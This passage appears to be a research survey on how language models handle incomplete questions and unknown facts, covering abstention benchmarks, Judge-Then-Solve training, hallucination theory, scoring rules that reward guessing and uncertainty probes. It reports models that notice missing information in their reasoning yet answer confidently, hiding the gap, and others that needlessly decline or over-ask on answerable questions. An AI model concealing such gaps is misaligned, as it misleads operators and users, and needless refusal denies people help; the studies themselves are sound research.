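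Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general effect of reasoning training. Tsvilodub and colleagues later compared six pairs of small and mid-sized open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining relative to answering. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for checkable answers push models towards definite replies. They also tested one model family after each training stage and found that recall on questions with missing context fell sharply when the model first learned to follow instructions. The training examples may have included few incomplete problems.

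A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it mislabeled abstentions and other replies at the same 12% rate, a true recall of r would be measured as 0.12 + 0.76r, and a 10-point difference between two models would shrink to 7.6 points. That cannot have been the case on every dataset, because some models scored close to zero and the formula gives a minimum of 0.12.

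### Tests of newer models

The newest models in that study date from early 2025, and later models do much better on at least part of the benchmark. One of the benchmark's sources is SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with passages that may or may not contain the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports results on 10,000 of these questions. The frontier models, which included versions of Claude and Gemini, answered only 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable ones. Open-weight models without special training for the task answered 29% to 51%.

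Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four AI models then judged whether each reply to the shortened conversations acknowledged the gap or gave a confident answer anyway. When only models from other companies judged the replies, the share of confident answers was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, the figure was 14%.

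Even the judges from other companies may have been too lenient. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges accepted 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. But Afrasyab also checked the 33 shortened prompts behind that sample and found that 14 could still be answered. Deleting text does not always remove something the answer needs, so some of AbstentionBench's shortened problems may also still be answerable.

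Models handle some kinds of missing information much worse than others. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a contest on answering questions from documents, reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 on questions that the documents could not answer, but 0.34 on underspecified ones. The benchmark's creators had also found low scores on underspecified questions, even with prompts that told models to ask for more information. A missing passage may be easier to notice because the model can compare the question with the text it was given, whereas noticing that a question is underspecified requires it to come up with a second interpretation.

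### The same questions with and without their subject

Incomplete questions may also be harder in other ways, so a high error rate on them does not show how many errors the missing information caused. To separate the two effects, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the referent, the person or thing the question is about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies.

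The researchers gave the complete and reduced forms of the questions to five open-weight models: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. The models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined, on 33.7% of the reduced questions and answered the rest. Of their answers, 39.1% were wrong for complete questions and 52.0% for reduced ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both forms of a question, it was right only on the complete form in 97 and only on the reduced form in 20.

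The wording of the answers gave little warning of errors or missing information. Across complete and reduced questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to reduced questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedging was a weak predictor of error, with an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.5 for chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to reduced questions (5.7%) named the referent the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The other 444 would have given an operator no sign that the model had filled a gap.

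When the models attempted reduced questions, they still got 48% right, so many of these questions cannot have been completely open, and some narrowed the answer considerably. The results therefore mix unanswerable questions with ones a good guesser could get right.

The scoring also needed a large correction. Two raters had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, contrary to their own rules, and the researchers later relabelled 247 replies as abstentions with help from an AI system. Of these, 238 were replies to reduced questions. They make up all but one of the final abstentions on those questions, and the exception is a reply that ran out of space, so the whole clarification rate depends on the relabelling. Without it, the error rate on reduced questions would have been about two-thirds. The relabelling seems right, since "which team do you mean?" is not a wrong answer. The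 researchers published every changed label.

The study by Sadi and colleagues has other limits. The researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest level and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking questions. They tested no proprietary models. Of the 142 questions, 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. Without those 14, the error rate still rose, from 34.1% to 48.8%.

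### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete question may have missed the gap, or it may have mentioned the gap in its reasoning and answered anyway. Gu and colleagues separate the two cases by examining the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. The detection rate is the share of incomplete questions for which the model writes in its reasoning that something is missing. The abstention rate is the share for which it declines to answer in its final reply.

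They tested two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on incomplete maths, science, history and medical questions. The DeepSeek model noticed the gap in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%. The Qwen model noticed it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. Each model therefore still answered in more than half of the cases where it had noticed the gap.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward favoured abstaining on incomplete questions. Afterwards, the Qwen model abstained in 63.6% of cases. The paper gives its detection rate as 77.8% in one place and 69.4% in the results table, so the remaining gap between detection and abstention was either about 14 or about 6 percentage points.

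A system may need to detect gaps to be valuable, but detecting a gap helps only if it changes the reply. A model can detect that a question leaves out necessary information and still give the operator an answer that conceals the gap.

### How Judge-Then-Solve works

Gu and colleagues tried to close this gap with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. Before solving a problem, the model lists the information in the question, checks whether anything essential is missing and writes a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and identify what is missing. Otherwise, it solves the problem as usual.

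The model first learned the format from 1,091 examples written by another AI system, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. A reply earned 1 point for using the format and 1 for matching its own verdict. If it did both, it earned another point for correctly answering a complete question or abstaining on an incomplete one, and lost a point for abstaining on a complete one. The table gives the totals.

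| Question | Verdict and reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "Unanswerable", abstains | 3 |
| Incomplete | "Answerable", answers | 2 |
| Incomplete | "Unanswerable", answers anyway | 1 |
| Complete | "Answerable", answers correctly | 3 |
| Complete | "Answerable", answers wrongly | 2 |
| Complete | "Unanswerable", abstains | 1 |

A small length adjustment, of up to 0.1 points, applied only to failures. It favoured shorter replies when the model had answered an incomplete question and longer ones when it had failed on a complete question.

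These numbers imply a threshold, much like Chow's rule. Let s be the model's probability that a question is complete, and a its chance of solving the question if so. Leaving out the length adjustment, answering earns 2 + s · a on average and abstaining earns 3 − 2s. Answering is better when

s > 1 / (2 + a)

If a is 0.9, the threshold is about 34%. A model that maximised its expected reward would therefore answer a question even if it put the chance that the question was incomplete at 60%. That may suit maths exercises, but a clinic would want a much larger penalty for answering incomplete questions. The reward also never favours abstaining on a complete question that the model cannot solve, so it trains the model to judge whether a question is complete rather than whether it can solve it.

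### What the training gained and lost

The table compares the method with the alternatives. "Prompt only" means the researchers told the original model to check for missing information first.

| Version | DeepSeek noticed | DeepSeek abstained | Qwen noticed | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% or 77.8% | 63.6% |
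| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained almost every time they noticed a gap. The training also made the DeepSeek model much better at noticing gaps. The Qwen model noticed them no more often than it did with a simple prompt, and it still missed the gap in 27% of cases. Almost all the remaining failures therefore occur because the model misses the gap, and a stricter link between verdict and reply cannot fix that.

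After training, the models did worse on complete questions. The share they attempted fell from 100% to 92.4% for the DeepSeek model and to 94.7% for the Qwen model. The reported rate of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. The correct-answer rates seem to cover only attempted questions, because one intermediate version had a higher rate of correct answers than of attempts. If so, the share of all complete questions that the models got right fell further, to about 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Qwen.

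Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many questions are incomplete. On that reading of the figures, it lowered the DeepSeek model's right answers on complete questions by 11.6 percentage points and raised its wrong answers by 4 points. On incomplete questions, it cut unsupported answers by about 70 points. If a wrong or unsupported answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the training is worthwhile once more than about 18% of questions are incomplete. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is about 7%.

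Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run could give different results, and they trained mostly on maths problems. In a check of 300 replies for each task, the automatic judges matched human labels about 96% of the time on both noticing and abstaining.

### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that when a question lacked information, reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. The rest was often redundant. They therefore designed a reward that falls as a model continues past that point:

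r = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 if the final reply is right, including a right decision to abstain, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10. If it abstains after 12 sentences, the reward is 0.92. If it abstains after 40, the reward is 0.63, and if it gives an answer after 40 instead, the reward is 0.13.

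Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives the gain as 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points, but it hardly shortened the reasoning. A direct penalty on length shortened the reasoning most and lowered accuracy by 9 points.

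In the same study, people labelled questions as "answerable" or "not definitively answerable". The 83 participants who passed the attention checks did this well above chance, and all the untrained reasoning models abstained less reliably. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who chose between two labels after seeing examples of each. The models had to write a reply, although their prompt warned them that information might be missing.

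### Other evidence of recognition without action

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models while they worked on flawed maths problems. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it looped, reconsidering the problem until it ran out of space. In more than half of the looping cases, the model correctly declined to answer at one or more of the points where the researchers stopped it and demanded an immediate answer.

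They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many did so correctly. This is weaker evidence that a model can recognize an unanswerable problem, because it may have found the flaw only after being told there was one.

Liu and colleagues then monitored the models' internal activity for signs that they recognized a problem as unanswerable, and intervened to encourage them to abstain. On the harder of two test sets, this raised the abstention rate from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points across the five models, a smaller loss than with Judge-Then-Solve, which was tested on different problems.

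Su and Cardie found a larger gap on everyday questions. When they asked ten models whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked the questions, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often.

The size of this gap is misleading, partly because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. If a model flags 70% of the ambiguous questions and half of the clear ones, only 65% of its flags are correct, compared with 57.5% if it flagged every question. Many of the questions also probably had a sensible default, in which case answering directly may have been the right choice. The models were old too, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

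Agents that operate a web browser can do more damage by guessing, because they may spend money or send messages. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play users who phrased tasks in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On average, the agents met 44% of the original requirements, compared with 69% when they received the full instructions.

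Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, however, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got it wrong, so omissions were not the main cause of the losses. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss. Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that noticing gaps is the most urgent improvement for such agents.

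### Declining questions that have an answer

A model that always abstains never answers an incomplete question, but it is useless because it doesn't answer complete ones either. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this unnecessary abstention directly in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, each with an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one that included the correct answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. A model that could tell the difference would abstain much more often on the second version.

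Eight models from 2026 differed widely in how often they abstained when the right answer was available. The rate was nearly zero for two ChatGPT models, about 6% for the Gemini models, 36% to 49% for the Claude models and 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Astra's rate rose to 74%, so if half the questions lacked a right answer, only 54% of its abstentions would be on those questions.

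However, many of these abstentions may have been sensible. Astra had the highest overall score and the highest accuracy on the questions it answered. The questions are also about obscure findings, and the models did not have the papers. A model that does not know the answer has good reason to abstain even if one of the options is right. Someone with the paper may be able to answer a question that the model cannot, so test designers have to specify for whom a question counts as answerable.

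The studies measure needless abstention in different ways, as the table shows.

| Study | Measure of needless abstention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted | Generally high |
| Sadi and colleagues | Share of complete questions declined | 1.7% |
| Gu and colleagues | Share of complete questions declined after Judge-Then-Solve | 7.6% and 5.3% |
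| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | −3 points |
| Su and Cardie | Share of clear questions judged ambiguous | About 10% for GPT-4, much higher for most others |
| Wilcox and colleagues | Share declined although a right option was present | 0% to 63% |

Afrasyab has no matching measure for the medical conversations, so a model that hedged every reply would have scored perfectly on the shortened versions.

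Precision can be higher in a test than in use if unanswerable questions are rarer in use, just as most novelty alarms are false when novelty is rare. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a sample of AbstentionBench in which 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable. A model that abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones would have a precision of 87% on that sample, but only 30% if 5% of users' questions were unanswerable.

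Training can also make a model ask too many questions. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) uses a small set of written cases to compare two models trained to work with users. Star-Gate often asked unnecessary questions when the request was explicit and easy to answer, while CollabLLM often began the task before finding out what the user wanted.

Reducing one error does not always increase the other. *SAGE-QA* reports that, in the SQuAD 2.0 test, fine-tuning three open-weight models led them to answer fewer unanswerable questions and decline fewer answerable ones. This is possible when a model gets better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Making it less willing to answer any question would reduce the first error but increase the second.

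## Facts a language model never learned

A language model never learned whether prednisone is safe with a drug released after the model's training data ended, but it may still give a confident answer to a dog owner who asks. Researchers call plausible but false answers hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

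### Why true training data does not prevent false statements

Developers first train a language model to reproduce the statistics of a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them.

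Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are false. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are false statements drawn at random. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can take this quiz without further training: it marks a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If e is the share of quiz items that it gets wrong, then

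error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own statements are false. The term δ measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The model can get a quiz item wrong by marking a false statement as valid, which happens only if it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating false statements as to its quiz error rate. The model can also mark a valid statement as false because its probability is too low. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements as often as they occur in the training distribution. If there are few valid statements, they can make up only a little of this output, and the rest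 is false.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. Of the 365 possible statements, one is true and 364 are false. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore marks every date as false and gets half the quiz wrong. With δ = 0, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the chance that a random date is wrong.

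### What facts seen once reveal

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such facts a model will lack. Suppose N training examples each answer a question or decline to, and let s be the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of which appear only once, its minimum error rate is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the formula's third term is about 0.9, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

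The errors can all be about facts the model never saw, rather than facts it saw once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, guesses the others and has an error rate close to the lower bound. Facts seen once matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a clinic's last 100 patients were each the only one of their breed, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next patient's breed will be new.

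This result assumes that the answers follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's. It also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this second assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it does not hold, though there could be fewer if users ask mostly about famous people.

Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these are usually mentioned in several places, so facts seen only once do not explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They attribute both these invented references and miscounted letters to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1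 spelled out the word and counted one.

### How a model can escape the floor

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. Suppose 90% of the training examples about a birthday state the date and 10% say that the writer doesn't know it. The model gives 100% of its probability to a reply that makes up 10% of the examples, so δ is 0.9 and the theorem's lower bound on errors disappears.

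Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem by itself. A calibrated model would admit ignorance as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever the model gives too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities reduces its loss.

Later training has other goals and can break this link. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. For example, a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

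Such a program can check exactly what is on its list, whereas a language model has to estimate what it knows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it can answer each question.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training may be able to teach a model to abstain, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores.

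The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With 1 point added for each correct answer and 1 subtracted for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

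### How an announced penalty changes the best policy

When errors are penalized, the best policy is to use the answering threshold derived earlier, which depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 10% on each of the last 30. The table gives its expected score.

| Penalty per error | Answer if confidence is above | Questions answered | Score | Score if it answers all 100 |
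|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 42 | 18 |
| 3 | 75% | 40 | 32 | −64 |
| 9 | 90% | 40 | 20 | −310 |

A model that has not been told the penalty for wrong answers cannot choose the right strategy. If it answers only the 40 questions it is most confident about, it scores 38 on a test without penalties, 21 points less than if it had also guessed on the rest.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open-rubric evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question. Such a test measures whether a model knows the answers and whether it abstains more when the penalty for errors is higher. They want developers to add these rules to the benchmarks that dominate rankings, because an extra hallucination test would have little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

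Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first without telling them how answers would be scored. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the researchers said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini scored lower in the first test because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

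### A test on four frontier models

The researchers also tested whether scoring rules would discourage developers from adopting a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the effect on SimpleQA without a stated rule.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
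|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered accuracy in every case, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9. At a penalty of 0, however, the researchers replaced the check with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers, so that result is weaker evidence for the check. The check also helps when errors are penalised but the questions do not state the rule. With 1 point deducted per error, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

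Announcing the penalty made the models more careful. With a penalty of 1 and no check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the rule. But the models were still not careful enough at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections and signs of change

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well on open-rubric tests and still misjudge how much an error would harm a dog owner who mentions no penalty. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also leave out replies such as "I would guess", which give an answer with a warning.

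Benchmarks reward guessing, but the researchers did not measure how much of the guessing this incentive causes. Developers can resist it, as OpenAI did when it released a model that scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor because it abstained more, but they may have commercial reasons not to. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, a reader's summary of a news story in *Science*, quotes the AI researcher Wei Xing as saying "fixing hallucinations would kill the product", since users might go elsewhere if ChatGPT often admitted ignorance.

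Some evidence suggests that scoring is changing. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Under this rule, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is still too lenient for drug doses. The knowledge test AA-Omniscience measures both accuracy and how often models hallucinate. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on it in spring 2026, but when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

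### Four ways to measure a model's uncertainty

Researchers have four main ways to estimate which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong.

Token probability methods estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each token as it writes. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71. The mean allows comparisons between answers of different lengths. A low value can mean that the model was guessing, or that it was sure of the answer but had several good ways to phrase it.

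Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. It can state a percentage, or it can judge whether its answer is true, and the software then reads the probability of the word "True". *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes such self-reports as badly miscalibrated, because models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Hedges in the answer are not a dependable substitute, since they barely predicted errors on the questions with a missing referent.

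Semantic entropy measures whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a drug was approved, and it answers 2019 five times, 2021 three times and 2017 twice. The entropy of these answers is 1.49 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave 2019, even in different words. The method suits guesses such as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, but the model must answer each question several times. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) adds that high entropy does not reveal why the model is uncertain. An ambiguous question could produce the same spread of answers as a missing fact.

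The fourth method is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. The developer collects answers, labels each as right or wrong and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a probe predicted correctness from the question alone, so a system could abstain before writing an answer. Probes take little compute to run, but they need labelled examples and access to the network, which users of proprietary models don't have.

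### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared these methods on two kinds of error. They put questions on science and general knowledge to four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They counted the error as repeated if all 15 had the same meaning as the original, and as varying otherwise. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from right answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

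| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, tested on the set it was trained on | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, tested on the other set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on repeated errors, largely because of how Tan and colleagues defined them. An error that never varies has almost no entropy, while some right answers do vary, so the method ranks the error as safer than those answers. The drop for the other three methods is more informative. A model that has learned something false may assign it a high probability, rate it as true and have much the same activations as when it recalls a fact.

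Repeated errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small model's hallucinations were identical in all ten answers. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If a model's varying errors fall from 30 per 100 questions to 10 while its repeated errors stay at 5, the share of errors that checking for agreement cannot catch rises from 14% to 33%. In frontier models, the errors that the two-answer check missed were also cases where the model judged that its answers agreed.

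A second model can help detect a model's errors if it has learned different things. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and combined probes on both. For repeated errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 when they tested the probes on the other set of questions. The models tested on Humanity's First Exam had more errors in common, but models may share weaknesses in reasoning more often than mistaken facts.

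These figures come from small models and short questions, so they do not show how well a probe would work on a current frontier model. They do suggest that ignorance and false belief produce different patterns of answers. A model that never learned a birthday is likely to give a different date each time it is asked, while one that learned the wrong birthday will probably repeat it.

### How recognising a name switches off "can't answer"

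Probes show that activations contain information about errors, but not whether the model uses that information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthened or suppressed them to see how the reply changed.

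The researchers found that Claude declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and it leads Claude to reply that it lacks enough information. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates features that suppress this group, so Claude answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, and Claude declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features artificially, Claude replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

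The same mechanism can fail without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, the known-name features may still suppress the default. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Suppressing the known-name features eventually made it decline.

This account is incomplete. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the network must contribute.

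### Whether different reasons for abstaining share a direction

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, examined whether three reasons for abstaining (ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests) share something inside a model. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one.

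For each reason, they averaged the activations for 64 questions that call for abstention and subtracted the average for the 64 matching questions that do not. The result is a direction r, a list of numbers that they scaled to length 1. They could then add it to the activations x while the model was working:

x′ = x + m · r

A positive m should make the model abstain more, and a negative m less. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, this worked for all three reasons where there was room for change. One question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The model originally answered 1940, but after the researchers added the ambiguity direction, it asked which bill the user meant.

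They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. This model's activations have 2,560 dimensions, and the similarity between two random directions in a space of that size typically differs from 0 by about 0.02. The overlap is therefore probably real, but even the most similar pair is almost perpendicular.

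The small overlap had practical effects. Subtracting the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a fictional film character, when it had previously expressed uncertainty. Trying to stop a model from refusing harmless requests could therefore make it hallucinate more. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less often on fictional names but barely changed how often it refused harmful requests.

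Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and their test questions came from the same process as the questions they used to define the directions. They measured whether a model abstained, but not whether its answers were correct when it didn't. Their questions about missing knowledge all use fictional names, so the direction they found may represent an unfamiliar name rather than an unknown answer.

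### Whether such signals amount to self-knowledge

Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) had earlier found directions inside language models that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Strengthening the direction that indicates non-recognition made a model refuse questions about people it knew. The researchers suggest that models can have self-knowledge, meaning "internal representations about their own capabilities".

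The Karpathy example shows why that description may be too generous. A model that recognises a name has usually learned facts about the person, so recognition is a useful sign that its answer will be right. But recognition doesn't show whether the model has learned the particular fact it is asked for. A person's name can appear thousands of times in the training text without their birthday ever appearing, and if so, the model will strongly recognise the name but can only guess the birthday.

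Tan and colleagues' probes come closer to self-assessment because they predict whether a particular answer is correct, and to some extent they still work on another kind of question. However, the researchers supplied the labels and trained the probes, and they did not show that the information the probes use affects whether the models answer. The known-name features do affect this, but they respond to the name rather than to the missing fact. The case would be stronger if researchers found a signal that falls when someone asks an obscure question about a famous person, and showed that this fall makes the model abstain.

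Such a signal still could not detect every gap. Suppose a regulator warned last month against giving prednisone with a heart drug that vets have used for years. Both names are familiar, and the model may correctly recall older advice that the combination is safe, so repeated answers would agree and a probe might find nothing unusual. However, the model could reason that its training data ended before last month and that drug warnings change, which would be a reason to check a current reference before replying.

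## Asking for the missing information or handing over to a person

A system that has noticed a gap can look up the missing fact, ask someone for it, carry on without it or pass the case to a person. Looking up a drug takes seconds, a blood test takes longer and costs more, and asking a question interrupts someone. Whether any of these is worthwhile depends on how much the missing fact could improve the decision.

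### What a missing lactate test is worth

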